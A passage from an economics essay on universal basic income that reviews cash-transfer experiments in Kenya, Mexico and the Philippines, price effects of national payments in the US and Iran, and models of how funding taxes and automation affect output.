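Where a shop has a few local rivals, the distance to them limits what it can charge. If the nearest other shop is a $5 bus ride away, the village shop can charge about $5 more per trip than its rival. Extra income does not widen that gap unless it makes people more reluctant to travel, and it may narrow the gap by allowing a second shop to open. Suppose a shop costs $50,000 a year to run and the village's purchases bring in $80,000 a year above the cost of the goods, which is enough for one shop but not two. If the payments raise that to $110,000, a second shop can open, as long as competition does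 not cut margins too far. Patents, licences and exclusive networks prevent this kind of entry, so lasting capture by sellers is more likely for patented drugs or broadband than for groceries.

George kept such monopolies separate from land, but noticed that both draw on the same money. A railway that charges high fares keeps gains that would otherwise raise the value of land along the line, so land values rise when fares fall. In Churchill's bridge example, landlords on the south side could collect the sixpence only after the toll ended.

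## Whether extra spending raises output or prices: experiments and national payments

Landlords can raise rents because nobody can quickly add homes. Whether extra spending on food, haircuts and bus rides raises output or prices depends on how easily sellers can produce more. Researchers have measured the effect of extra spending by giving money to whole villages and recording changes in sales and prices.

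### An experiment in 653 Kenyan villages

*General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) reports the most thorough test, which took place between 2014 and 2017 in Siaya County, a poor rural part of western Kenya. The researchers worked with GiveDirectly, a charity that one of them had co-founded. It sent about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 households, in three payments over eight months. Only households with thatched roofs, about a third of the total, qualified. The money equalled 75 percent of a recipient household's usual annual spending. In the twelve months when payments peaked, it came to about 16 percent of GDP in the villages that received it.

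Recipients shop in other villages, so simply comparing paid and unpaid villages would miss the money they spend there. The researchers therefore randomised twice. They divided the area into 68 groups of villages and randomly chose 33 as high-intensity areas, where two-thirds of the villages received payments, compared with one-third in the other 35 groups. They then randomly chose which villages in each group to pay, so the amount of cash near a household varied by chance, even for households that received nothing.

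Egger and colleagues surveyed more than 8,000 households, typically eleven months after the last payment. Recipients were spending 13 percent more than they otherwise would have, and so were people who had received nothing. The non-recipients' incomes had risen by about $225 a year in purchasing-power terms, mostly from wages, and they had not borrowed, run down their savings or relied on gifts from neighbours. Business revenue was 65 percent higher in villages that received payments and 48 percent higher in villages that did not.

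The researchers then calculated the transfer multiplier in two ways. Extra household spending and business investment over 29 months came to $2.58 for each dollar given. Extra wages, profits, rental income and business taxes, measured with separate data, came to $2.47. The average is about 2.5, but its standard error is 1.39, so the true multiplier could plausibly lie anywhere between zero and five. If the true multiplier were 1, chance would produce an estimate this high about one time in seven.

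The surveys also collected little data on the first nine months, when recipients probably spent the most. Without those months, the two estimates fall to 2.07 and 1.44. When Egger and colleagues used data from an earlier GiveDirectly trial nearby to cover them, the spending estimate rose to 3.14, or 2.52 after they subtracted goods bought from outside the area.

Surveyors recorded the prices of 70 products in 61 markets every month. The payments raised prices by only 0.1 percent on average, and by 0.4 percent in the month when the area around a market received the most cash. No product's price rose by more than 1.2 percent.

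### Why Kenyan shops could sell more at the same prices

Output rose even though households' total working hours hardly changed and businesses invested little more than before. Egger and colleagues estimate that the extra hours of paid work could explain a rise in output of about 5 percent, much less than the rise they found.

The researchers think the businesses had been idle for much of the day. The average business outside farming had 1.9 customers an hour, and 69 percent had a single worker. A grain mill needs a machine and an operator even when few people bring grain. If each customer takes ten minutes, a miller with two customers an hour is idle for the other forty minutes and could serve three times as many people without hiring anyone.

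Egger and colleagues called this explanation speculative because they had not measured idle time. Walker, Shah and colleagues (2024) measured it in *Slack and Economic Development* by logging the hours that machines ran, discreetly watching what employees were doing, and asking owners what it would cost to produce more. They found the most idle time in tiny firms, in remote markets and in trades where a worker serves one customer at a time. A small business cannot hire part of a worker or buy part of a mill, so it often has more capacity than its customers need.

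Walker and colleagues built these limits into a model of the same area, which gives a multiplier of 1.5 and a price rise of 1.3 percent. The multiplier is well within the experiment's margin of error. The price rise is higher than the original estimate because the original method compared markets with a lot of cash nearby to markets with little. If traders carry a price rise across the whole area, it appears in both groups and the comparison misses it. Even so, 1.3 percent is small for payments of this size.

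Labor and land may have become more expensive. People who had received no payment reported hourly wages about 19 cents higher, on a base of 70 cents, and households valued land 9 to 14 percent higher. Both estimates are imprecise, and the land estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Increases in wages and land prices would still fit the theory of capture, because extra money does not create more labor or land in a village within two years.

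### How much of the money the Kenyan treasury recovered

Despite their high multiplier, the payments recovered little of their cost through local taxes. Egger and colleagues found that local businesses paid about 4 cents more in tax for each dollar given, and households' own tax payments hardly changed. This estimate leaves out taxes on goods made elsewhere in Kenya.

The recovery formula gives a similar answer. Recipients spent about 93 cents of each dollar within 27 months, including about 76 cents on things produced locally. Four cents of tax on $2.47 of extra income is a rate of about 1.6 percent. With that rate and a marginal propensity to consume of 0.76, the formula gives a recovery of 5 percent.

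It is tempting to take the multiplier of 2.5, assume a tax rate of 30 percent and conclude that a richer country would recover 75 percent. But the tax would also take money out of each round of spending and so reduce the multiplier. The table keeps the Kenyan spending habits and changes only the tax rate:

| Tax on each extra dollar | Multiplier | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | 3.0 | 5% |
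| 15% | 2.1 | 32% |
| 30% | 1.6 | 49% |
| 45% | 1.3 | 59% |

Large multipliers like Kenya's therefore occur where governments collect very little tax. If recipients had spent all 93 cents on goods made in Kenya, a 30 percent tax would have recovered 80 percent of the payments' cost, but only if producers everywhere could meet the extra demand as easily as the village millers did.

The experiment cannot show what would happen if a government made such payments to its whole population. The money came from donors outside the area, so no taxpayer there had less to spend. It amounted to less than 0.1 percent of Kenya's GDP, too little to make the central bank raise interest rates. Recipients also knew the payments would stop, so businesses had little reason to expect permanently higher costs. Egger and colleagues warn that printing money for a national programme would probably affect prices differently.

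### Mexican villages with few shops

Prices did rise in some other places. In the early 2000s Mexico's government tested food aid in about 200 poor villages. It randomly assigned half to receive a monthly box of packaged food, a quarter to receive 150 pesos (about $15) a month per household, and a quarter to receive nothing. About 89 percent of households qualified, and the cash raised total village income by 7 percent.

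Cunha, De Giorgi and Jayachandran (2019) found in *The Price Effects of Cash Versus In-Kind Transfers* that giving households cash raised the prices of the foods in the aid boxes by only 0.2 percent, while delivering the boxes lowered those prices by 3.7 percent. Both kinds of aid made households better off, but the boxes also brought in more food.

The effects differed from the average in the poorer, smaller and more remote half of the villages, where the cash raised income by 10 percent and food prices by about 1.5 percent. If food takes 60 percent of a village's spending, sellers there captured about 9 cents of each dollar through higher prices. The 1.5 percent estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could be zero. Within this half, the gap in food prices between villages given cash and those given boxes, about 5 percent, is more certain.

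Cunha and colleagues tested two possible reasons for the gap. In villages where prices moved with those in Mexico City, a sign that traders could easily bring in goods when local prices rose, the gap was under 1 percent. It was about 6 percent in villages where prices were less closely linked. The gap was also 5.5 percent in villages where shopkeepers gave discounts on larger purchases, a sign of weak competition, and zero elsewhere.

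A simple model of competition shows why the number of shops matters. If N identical shops pay c for each unit, and d is the price at which nobody would buy, the price settles at:

**price = (d + N × c) / (N + 1)**

The village pharmacy in the previous section charged $6 a pack, and would raise its price by $1 if the most anyone would pay rose by $2. Four such pharmacies would charge $3.60 and raise their price by only 40 cents.

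New shops should eventually open where prices are high, but the gap had not closed 8 to 22 months into the programme. Even with the payments, a village of a few hundred people may not spend enough to support another shop.

### Egg prices in the Philippines

The Philippine government pays poor families monthly if they meet conditions such as sending their children to school. Filmer, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Cash Transfers, Food Prices, and Nutrition Impacts on Ineligible Children*, found that the programme raised the prices of perishable foods in some markets. It also raised stunting (being too short for one's age) by 11 percentage points among children whose families did not qualify. The effects remained two and a half years after the programme began.

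*Cash Transfers and Inflation* (Allen and Gentilini, 2025) reviews twelve studies, including this one. In villages where more than 65 percent of households qualified, the programme raised egg prices by 6 percent but did not change the prices of rice and sugar. Across all villages, the rise in egg prices was 1.7 percent, with a margin of error that includes zero. One of the study's researchers gives a higher figure of up to 25 percent in the Center for Global Development's *When Does Cash Affect Prices*.

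Eggs and rice differ in supply elasticity. Rice stores well, so a trader can send another sack when the price rises. Eggs break and spoil, and a farmer has to raise more hens to produce more of them. In national data, perishable foods in general became more expensive as the programme spread, while other foods did not.

The finding on stunting is harder to interpret. A 6 percent rise in the price of eggs looks too small to stunt one child in nine on its own. Price rises for other perishable foods may have added to the harm, and many of the families that just missed qualifying were nearly as poor as the recipients. A result from a subset of villages is also more likely to be due to chance than one from the whole sample. The finding is still a serious warning about targeted payments, because families that didn't qualify faced the higher prices without the money that a basic income would at least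 have given them.

The payments equalled about 15 percent of local income at typical coverage in the Philippines and 16 percent in Kenya's peak year, so size alone does not explain why prices rose only in the Philippines. The Philippine villages where prices rose were remote, whereas the Kenyan area is densely populated and has a main international road running through it.

The payments also differed in how long they lasted. The Center for Global Development post argues that a monthly income raises spending for longer than a single windfall, and so puts more pressure on prices. That is plausible, but a lasting payment also gives farmers a reason to buy hens that a single good month would not, so supply should eventually catch up. The Philippine price rise persisted for two and a half years, which suggests that this takes a long time in remote places.

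### Remote markets and idle shopkeepers

Walker and colleagues expect more inflation in busy town markets than in remote ones, because town shops have fewer idle hours and so reach capacity and raise prices sooner. In the original Kenyan analysis, however, the small price rises for goods that are hard to transport appeared only in the most isolated markets.

Both can be right, because the price of an egg in a shop has two parts: the cost of the egg and the cost of the shopkeeper's time. Remote shopkeepers have plenty of spare time, so they can sell more without charging more for it. But the egg has to come along a bad road from a farm that cannot quickly produce more. Remoteness therefore keeps down the price of milling or tailoring and pushes up the price of fresh food, while being in a town does the opposite.

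The supply of skilled services can be as inelastic as that of eggs. Allen and Gentilini cite an Indonesian programme that paid pregnant women only if a doctor or midwife delivered the baby. Midwives' charges for a normal delivery rose 10 percent, since a country cannot train more midwives in a few months.

Prices can also stay low because goods arrive from elsewhere. Kim and VanVuren (2026), in *Slackness, Openness, and the Anatomy of Cash Transfer Multipliers*, model both this explanation and idle local shops, using data from a GiveDirectly trial in Malawi that gives about $550 to every adult in the chosen villages. Spending at idle local shops becomes local income, whereas spending on goods from outside raises local consumption but sends the income to producers elsewhere. Comparing the rise in consumption with the rise in local income helps to separate the two explanations.

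They find that Malawi has both idle shops and heavy use of outside goods, and predict a multiplier of 1.1 to 1.5, compared with 1.6 to 2.5 for Kenya under the same model. The range depends on how quickly people change jobs, and the multiplier is higher if they stay on their farms. When customers have more money, farmers leave their fields to open stalls, but the total number of customers stays the same, so the village loses part of its harvest and gains no extra trade.

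Kim and VanVuren also point out that large enough payments would use up the idle capacity, after which prices would rise. In their model, smaller payments to more villages therefore work better. One village can buy from its neighbours, but if every village receives money at once, the neighbours' shops are also full of customers. A national payment can draw only on the country's own spare capacity and on imports, which the country has to pay for with exports, borrowing or a weaker currency.

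### Yearly and monthly payments to everyone

Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 in recent years. Allen and Gentilini report that Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu, in *Universal Cash Transfers and Inflation* (2022), found no statistically significant rise in prices over the years to 2015. Jones and Marinescu's employment study, mentioned earlier, compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had followed similar trends before the dividend began. They found no overall effect on employment, and suggest that some people may work less when they receive money, but that the spending creates roughly enough jobs in shops and services to offset this.

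Alaska's dividend provides the longest record of a universal payment, and it supports the view that a small one is harmless. However, the dividend is roughly a tenth of the $12,000 benchmark, and most goods in Alaska arrive from other states. Because the payment is permanent, researchers can't compare Alaska before and after it ends, so their comparison also depends on how well other states show what would have happened in Alaska without the dividend.

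A South Korean trial in 2026 and 2027 is closer to a monthly basic income. It pays each resident of a group of rural counties with shrinking populations 150,000 won (about $100) a month in vouchers that can be spent only in their county. This keeps the money in the county, which should raise the local multiplier. But residents also cannot use the vouchers elsewhere when local prices rise, so sellers in a county with few shops could raise prices, as happened in the remote Mexican villages. Higher sales would be weak evidence of success if they came from people moving in to collect the payment, because those people would spend less in the places they left.

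Evidence from food aid in rich countries suggests moderate effects on prices. Allen and Gentilini report a study of American food stamps in which a 1 percent increase in benefits raised grocery prices by 0.08 percent, and by more where a few chains dominated. In remote parts of northern Canada, higher child benefits were associated with higher food prices, which the researchers attribute to shops having no competitors.

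### The American cheques of 2020 and 2021

The US government sent most adults up to $1,200 in the spring of 2020, $600 around the end of that year and $1,400 from March 2021. Together the cheques cost a little over $800 billion, or about 4 percent of a year's GDP, while the yardstick payment would cost 11 percent every year. Inflation stayed low in 2020, then reached 7 percent by the end of 2021 and peaked at 9.1 percent in June 2022.

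Economists have tried to separate the effect of government support on inflation from the effects of oil prices, broken supply chains and the reopening of shops. In *Why Is U.S. Inflation Higher than in Other Countries?* (2022), Oscar Jordà and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco compared the United States with other rich countries, which faced the same shortages but supported household incomes much less. They put that difference into a standard equation for inflation and concluded that the support had added about 3 percentage points to US inflation by the end of 2021.

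François de Soyres, Ana Maria Santacreu and Henry Young reached a similar figure, about 2.5 points, in *Fiscal Policy and Excess Inflation During Covid-19* (2022). They found that countries with larger support packages bought more goods but did not noticeably produce more, which is nearly the opposite of what happened in Kenya.

In *Quantifying the Inflationary Impact of Fiscal Stimulus Under Supply Constraints* (2023), Julian di Giovanni and colleagues modeled many industries linked by supply chains, with some industries short of workers. They attributed about two-thirds of the model's inflation to stronger demand, and at least half of that to government support. On those figures, the support caused a third or more of the inflation.

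In *What Caused the U.S. Pandemic-Era Inflation?* (2023), Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard estimated linked equations for prices, wages and expectations. They found that most of the early surge came from energy, food and shortages in particular industries, and that the tight labour market contributed little at first. Their result is compatible with the estimates of 2.5 to 3 points, despite the apparent disagreement, because their method counts a shortage of cars the same way whether it results from too few computer chips or too many buyers with cheques.

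These estimates cover all government support, including unemployment benefits and aid to businesses, so the cheques alone added less. The companion paper by Angeletos and colleagues, described earlier, also suggests that the cheques had a modest effect. Inflation in the euro area passed 10 percent in 2022 with much less direct support to households, so the cheques cannot be the main cause of the peak.

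Prices barely moved after the government sent the $1,200 cheques, when shops had closed and unemployment was nearly 15 percent. They rose soon after it sent the $1,400 cheques, when unemployment was about 6 percent and factories were short of parts. The comparison is imperfect because households had saved much of the earlier money and spent part of it in 2021. It still fits the view that a payment's effect on output and prices depends on how much more sellers can supply.

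Brazil made an even larger emergency payment during the pandemic, worth 12 percent of national income. A study that Allen and Gentilini cite found that a 1 percent increase in the grant raised inflation by 0.013 percent. They multiply this by 12 and conclude that the programme added 0.16 percent to prices. This appears to be a mistake, because a grant worth 12 percent of national income is not the same as a 12 percent increase in the grant. The study is better evidence about small changes to the payment than about the whole programme. Brazil, too, made its payments while much of its economy was idle.

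### Iran's cash payments

Iran came closest to a substantial national basic income. In December 2010 the government sharply raised the prices of fuel, electricity and bread, which it had heavily subsidised, and began paying almost everyone 455,000 rials a month. This was worth about $45 at the time, or roughly 29 percent of the median household's income.

Inflation in Iran rose from around 10 percent in 2010 to more than 30 percent in 2013, and the payments were only one of several causes. Higher fuel prices directly raised the cost of nearly everything, and in 2012 international sanctions cut oil exports and the rial collapsed. The government also raised too little from the higher energy prices to cover the payments. Nobody has cleanly separated the effects of these causes, so Iran's experience does not prove that a large universal payment causes high inflation.

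Iran's cash transfer does show how inflation erodes a payment fixed in money terms. The government kept the monthly sum at 455,000 rials for years. At 25 percent inflation, a fixed payment loses about half its value in three years. The real cost to the state falls at the same rate, which can look like self-financing, but the recipients bear the loss.

Some Iranian politicians complained that the money made people idle. Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei tested this in *Cash Transfers and Labor Supply* (2018) by comparing households for which the payment was a larger share of income with those for which it was a smaller share. They found no evidence that it reduced work overall.

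### Spare capacity, reach and funding

Side by side, the main cases look like this:

| Place | Payment | Source of the money | Effect on prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan villages | 16% of local GDP in the peak year, once | Outside donors | 0.1%, or 1.3% in the later model |
| Remote Mexican villages | 10% of village income, monthly | National government | Food up about 1.5% |
| Philippine villages with high coverage | 15% of village income or more, monthly for years | National government | Eggs up 6%, rice and sugar unchanged |
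| Alaska | $1,000 to $2,000 a person, yearly | Oil fund | No significant rise |
| United States, 2020–21 | Cheques worth 4% of GDP, within a larger package | Federal borrowing | 2.5 to 3 points of inflation from the package |
| Iran from 2010 | 29% of median household income, monthly | Higher energy prices | Inflation above 30% by 2013, with several causes |

Extra spending raised output where sellers had idle hours and could restock easily, and raised prices where a good was perishable, a skill was scarce or a shop had no rivals. The American case shows that even an advanced economy can run short of goods when the whole country spends at once. Rich countries also have less spare capacity in ordinary times. Walker and colleagues note that American businesses use over 20 percent more of their capacity than those in Nigeria or Sierra Leone.

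Automation could change this for some goods. A software service can serve another thousand customers at almost no extra cost, and a robot that is idle at night can work then, just as the Kenyan mill could grind more grain. Midwives and fresh eggs would remain as scarce unless automation increased their supply too.

For a national basic income, the source of the money matters as much as spare capacity. Suppose low, middle and high earners spend 90, 60 and 30 cents of each extra dollar. A payment of 11 percent of GDP, funded by borrowing and split equally among the three groups, would raise spending by about 6.6 percent of GDP before later rounds of spending. Even if every unemployed American found work of average productivity, output would rise by only about 4.5 percent, as calculated earlier. American producers could not meet all the extra demand, so prices or imports would have to rise,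 or the central bank would have to raise interest rates to hold spending down.

If a flat tax pays for the basic income instead, as in the three-household example, spending rises only because money moves from richer to poorer households. Assuming the same spending habits, the first-round increase is about 1.5 percent of GDP, less than a quarter as much. Some prices would still rise in places where low-income households shop, but the national economy could probably meet the extra demand. Taxes on that scale remove most of the inflation risk, but also most of the extra spending that was expected to help recover the program's cost.

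## Whether the taxes behind a basic income shrink the economy

Taxes would hold down the inflation that a national payment might cause, but they may also reduce what the economy produces. People with an unconditional income can work less (the income effect), and the tax lowers what they keep from an extra hour of work, which makes that hour less worthwhile (the substitution effect). The income effects partly cancel out because net payers become poorer and have a reason to work more, but the substitution effects add up because nearly every worker keeps less of each extra dollar.

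People may also save less, because the payment partly replaces an emergency fund and the tax leaves them less to put aside. Lower saving means fewer machines and buildings, so each hour of work produces less. Over a generation, parents may spend less on their children's education if taxes take more of the extra pay that education brings.

### A tax on a shrinking base

In an earlier example, workers received 60 percent of GDP and paid 35 percent of that income in tax, which raised 21 percent of GDP. Suppose the government wants to fund a payment of 11 percent of GDP from wages alone, so that the wage tax must raise 32 percent of GDP in total. If nobody worked less, a rate of 53 percent would be enough. But workers would then keep 47 cents of each extra dollar instead of 65. If they worked less as a result, total wages would fall and the government would have to raise the rate again.

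The outcome depends on the elasticity of labour supply, e, the percentage by which people work more when their take-home pay per hour rises by one percent. Starting from a GDP of 100, a tax rate t raises:

**revenue = t × 60 × ((1 − t) / 0.65)^e**

| Elasticity of labour supply | Tax rate needed | Fall in work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53% | none |
| 0.1 | 55% | 4% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 12% |
| 0.5 | no rate is high enough | – |

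At an elasticity of 0.5, revenue peaks at 28.6 percent of GDP, at a tax rate of 67 percent. The largest payment a wage tax could fund would be 7.6 percent of GDP. For a closely related measure, Sahm and colleagues note that studies of individual workers tend to find values near zero, while studies of whole economies often find values near one. Much of the disagreement about tax-funded payments comes from this difference.

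### What Daruich and Fernández found

Daruich and Fernández (2024), in *Universal Basic Income*, simulated paying every American adult $8,000 a year in 2000 prices, or about $1,000 a month in 2020 prices. People in their model go to school, perhaps attend college, work, raise a child and retire. Their wages are unpredictable, they are sometimes out of work for years, and they can borrow only a limited amount. Parents spend money on their children's skills and give them money when the children turn 16. The government leaves existing benefits in place and raises the tax on wages until its budget balances.

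Daruich and Fernández found that in the long run output falls by 19.5 percent, hours worked by 21.3 percent and the capital stock by 25.8 percent. The average marginal tax rate on wages roughly doubles, from about 32 to 67 percent. Measured by the share of consumption people would give up to avoid the policy, the average welfare loss is 5.9 percent for people who are adults when it starts and 21.9 percent for those born into the new economy. Income inequality roughly halves, but only 27 percent of adults gain.

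Capital receives a third of income in the model, so losing a quarter of the capital stock lowers output by about 9.5 percent on its own. The drop in work and skills accounts for the rest of the decline. Because output shrinks, payments that cost 18 percent of GDP at the start eventually cost about 22 percent.

That 18 percent matters when comparing the result with the 11 percent yardstick. Paying the same $12,000 a year takes a smaller share of today's GDP, because prices and incomes have risen since 2020. Scaling the output loss down in proportion gives about 12 percent. The actual loss from a smaller payment would probably be lower still, because the damage from a tax usually grows faster than its rate.

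The model also suggests why a small trial could mislead. In the 2022 version of the paper, Daruich and Fernández first give the payment to a single generation that pays no extra tax. Parents then spend 6.7 percent more on their children's skills, and their working hours fall by 9.6 percent. When everyone receives the payment and taxes fund it, parents spend 11.5 percent less on their children's skills, and working hours fall by more than twice as much.

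They then switched off parts of the model to find which link does the most damage:

| Held fixed | Welfare of current adults | Welfare of people born later |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −6.0% | −22.3% |
| Children's skills | −5.9% | −12.6% |
| Capital stock and interest rate | +2.4% | −4.2% |
| Both | +2.7% | −0.8% |

The larger effect comes through capital. When people save less, companies have less equipment, wages fall, and the government collects less tax on capital, so it has to tax wages more. Daruich told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that people who expect money from the government no longer need rainy-day savings, which reduces capital further.

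The version with fixed capital roughly describes a country that can borrow abroad at a constant interest rate. Small open economies come closer to this than the United States does. This version is too favourable even for them, because it does not subtract foreign lenders' returns from what residents can spend.

The size of the loss is uncertain. A working paper by Daruich and Fernández (2020), revised in January 2021, found that a payment worth 17 percent of GDP reduced output by 12.9 percent and long-run welfare by 9.1 percent, while current adults gained 1 percent on average. The published version assumes, among other changes, that people's hours respond more strongly to pay. With nearly the same payment, the long-run welfare loss more than doubled and current adults lost on average.

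### Other ways to fund the payment

The choice of tax changes the results at least as much. Daruich and Fernández find that output falls by 7.1 percent with a consumption tax, compared with 19.5 percent with a wage tax, and that people gain on average both now and later under the consumption tax. That tax has to rise from 5 to about 43 percent of the price of goods. In their model, an extra dollar of wages buys about 64 cents' worth of goods before the policy, 48 cents' worth with the consumption tax and 31 cents' worth with the wage tax. The consumption tax does less harm because pensioners and people living off their wealth pay it too.

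But the gain does not come from the basic income. Raising the consumption tax by the same amount and using the money to cut taxes on wages increased long-run welfare by 14.4 percent, twice as much as with the basic income. If a wage tax funded the basic income, savings on bureaucracy would not be enough for people born later to gain. The savings would have to reach nearly half the cost of all public employees.

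*Universal Basic Income in an Entrepreneurial Economy* (Awal and Hashmi, 2025) adds business owners to a similar model. It studies a basic income of $10,000 a year per adult, which raises government spending by 7.8 percent of GDP. Owners can borrow only in proportion to their own wealth. If an owner can run a business worth 1.5 times her savings, each dollar that tax removes from those savings shrinks the business by $1.50. More people start businesses when they have a guaranteed income, but higher interest rates and smaller savings make each business smaller, and output falls.

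| Tax that funds the payment | Daruich and Fernández, long-run welfare | Awal and Hashmi, welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Wages or income | −21.9% | −6.2% |
| Wealth (2.2% a year) | – | −2.1% |
| Consumption | +7.2% | +3.7% |

Awal and Hashmi also find that the loss is much smaller when they hold the capital stock fixed. So in both models, which have different payments and different households, lower investment causes most of the loss, and taxing consumption avoids much of it.

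Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Effect on Households of Different Methods of Financing a UBI* (2018) estimates that GDP would fall by 1.7 percent if a payroll tax funded a payment costing $1.5 trillion a year, a much smaller fall than its estimate for borrowing, described earlier. The loss is smaller because the government doesn't compete with companies for savings, and because households as a group are no richer, so they have less reason to cut their hours. The payment cost about 7 percent of GDP, so the loss is roughly a quarter of a percent for each percent of GDP spent. In Daruich and Fernández's model it is slightly more than one percent. Part of the difference may be that their figure describes an economy that has had generations to adjust.

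### What the models leave out

Sahm and colleagues, of the Jain Family Institute, a research organisation that studies guaranteed income, object to the assumptions behind most of these results. The models assume that the economy already produces as much as it can, so government spending can only displace private spending. In the models, people can also generally work as many hours as they want at the going wage, so a worker who cuts back always reduces output. In a recession, somebody else might take those hours. Sahm and colleagues cite research finding that in recessions, government transfers raise GDP by more than they cost, while in good years private investment falls by enough to offset some or nearly all of the gain.

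They also question the link between interest rates and investment. American interest rates fell for decades while federal debt rose, and some research suggests that companies invest mainly because they expect sales. A basic income would raise sales to poorer households, an effect the models leave out.

These models also treat children and education narrowly. People in them study only to earn more, so a tax on high wages always discourages college, whereas real students also value the health, status and choice of neighbourhood that education brings. A parent who works less to spend time with a child may raise that child's skills, but only the lost work shows up in GDP. Sahm and colleagues add that people who find their jobs onerous benefit from working less. Welfare still falls in Daruich and Fernández's model, even though their measure includes free time.

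The criticism about spare capacity is strongest in a slump. It matters less for long-run forecasts, unless the economy would run below capacity for decades, as Nikiforos and colleagues assume. Sahm and colleagues also complained that none of the six models they reviewed had been tested with different labour-supply elasticities. That applies to the early version of Daruich and Fernández's paper, but the later version included a test with a lower elasticity, and the losses were smaller but still large.

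### How much less people work when they receive money

The best American evidence on hours worked comes from a trial by OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman helped to fund. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The trial enrolled 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 with low incomes in Texas and Illinois. Researchers randomly assigned 1,000 of them to receive $1,000 a month for three years and the other 2,000 to receive $50 a month.

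People who received the larger payment worked 1.3 to 1.4 hours a week less than the others, and their partners cut back by a similar amount. They were also 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labour market. Their own income, not counting the payments, was about $1,500 a year lower, or 13 cents for each extra dollar they received. They spent most of the time they gained on leisure. They did not move into better jobs, and on average did not study significantly more, though younger participants may have.

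If all 267 million American adults earned $1,500 less, earnings would fall by roughly $400 billion, or 1.4 percent of GDP. At 30 cents per dollar, the government would lose about $120 billion in tax, which would add about 4 percent to the cost of the payments. Well-off people would probably react less, since $12,000 matters less to them. But a permanent income could reduce earnings more than the trial did, because participants knew the money would stop after three years and so had a good reason not to give up a career. The trial also measured only the effect of receiving the money, without a tax to fund it, while in the models much of the loss comes from the taxes and from lower saving.

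Smaller trials give mixed results. In Compton, California, low-income households received about $500 a month for two years. *Household Responses to Guaranteed Income* (Balakrishnan, Chan and colleagues, 2024) found no effect on the work of people with full-time jobs, but part-time workers became 13 percentage points less likely to work. Alaska's smaller dividend, described earlier, did not change employment overall.

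The Baby's First Years trial tests whether cash improves children's development by giving some low-income mothers $333 a month and others $20, starting soon after a birth. When the children were four, researchers found no significant difference between the two groups in language or other measures of development. This makes it less likely that cash alone will produce a more skilled workforce. The trial does not test Daruich and Fernández's prediction, which concerns parents who pay higher taxes.

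### The dispute after the 2026 midterms

Joshua Bandoch of the Competitive Enterprise Institute and Kevin Corinth (2026) urged the new Democratic Congress to reject a basic income. In *Universal Basic Income Could Worsen Inflation and Reduce Employment*, published in *National Review*, they warned that an alliance of Democrats and technology companies could create an entitlement costing trillions of dollars a year. They expect it to revive inflation and discourage work, and they prefer training, apprenticeships and benefits that reward employment.

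Taxes would remove most of the inflation risk, and the "trillions" figure is a gross cost. The objection that people would work less has better support, because the OpenResearch trial found a modest fall in hours worked.

The size of the national fall again depends on the elasticity. Sahm and colleagues point to an earlier simulation by Corinth, Bruce Meyer and others of the 2021 child tax credit expansion, which removed the credit's work requirement. In that simulation, with an elasticity of one, 1.5 million parents stopped working and deep child poverty did not fall. Sahm and colleagues calculate that, with an elasticity near zero, the same policy would have cut deep child poverty by 39 percent.

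A week after the *National Review* article, Lee (2026) made the opposite argument about work in *A Working State Needs a Basic Income*, using British benefits. A means-tested benefit shrinks as its recipient earns more, so it penalises progress. A basic income stays the same, so Lee argues that it removes the penalty. Lee also doubts that employment, education and training capture everything people contribute to society.

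Lee is right about the people who receive such benefits, but the tax shifts part of the penalty for earning more to others. If a benefit falls by 60 cents for each extra dollar earned, a recipient keeps 40 cents. With a basic income and a 20 percent flat tax, she would keep 80 cents. A nurse who earns too much to qualify for the benefit loses nothing to it now, but the tax would take 20 cents of each extra dollar she earns. Better-paid people do most of the paid work, measured by earnings, so total output could fall even if more poor people took jobs.

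The effect on the economy depends largely on the size of the basic income. Luduvice (2024), in *The Macroeconomic Effects of Universal Basic Income Programs*, simulated replacing America's income-support programmes with a basic income that cost the same, and output and employment rose. Both fell when he raised the payment to $1,000 a month, with a much higher consumption tax. But replacing existing benefits at equal cost would give many current recipients less, since the same money would go to far more people.

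### What automation does to the cost of taxation

If machines do more of the production, a fall in working hours reduces output less. Suppose everyone works 10 percent less and the stock of machines does not change. When workers receive 60 percent of income, output falls by about 6 percent. When they receive 20 percent, it falls by about 2 percent, and under full automation it does not fall at all. This is the best reason to think that the objection about people working less will weaken with time.

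Daruich and Fernández reach a gloomier answer. They simulated automation by making workers more likely to lose their jobs for four years or longer, without changing their chances of finding work again. Then they introduced the same payment:

| Jobs destroyed over 24 years | Fall in output | Rise in marginal tax rate on wages | Long-run welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (no extra automation) | 19.5% | 34.5 points | −21.9% |
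| 5% | 21.5% | 36.1 points | −23.6% |
| 15% | 27.1% | 41.3 points | −30.7% |

Fewer people have wages to tax, so those who still work pay more. The loss for current adults hardly changes, because the payment protects them against job losses they could not have prepared for.

The exercise captures only part of automation, however. Daruich and Fernández raise productivity just enough to make up for the lost workers, and capital's share of income stays at a third. They acknowledge that they did not design the model to study automation and that a full account would specify who receives the returns. Their result therefore applies to an economy where machines replace people without making the country much richer, and where the government still relies on taxing wages.

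A government could tax capital instead, but this can lower the economy's growth rate. Suppose machines do all the work, owners earn 15 percent a year on their capital, and they reinvest half of what they keep after tax. The earlier calculation put the necessary tax rate at 41 percent with a basic income of 11 percent of GDP, and it would be 30 percent without one. The economy then grows by 4.4 percent a year with the basic income and 5.25 percent without it. After twenty years, output has more than doubled in both cases, but it is about 15 percent lower with the basic income, and people can't make up the difference by working harder. A consumption tax would avoid much of this loss, because owners would pay nothing on the money they reinvest.

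Capital can also leave the country. Benzell and Ye (2024) modelled this at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab in *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI*, using seventeen world regions that compete for investment. They assume that AI lowers workers' share of income ten times faster than present trends. In the simulation, capital's share of US income rises from 34 to 60 percent by 2060, and US GDP in 2050 is more than 70 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. They then add a payment of $5,000 a year.

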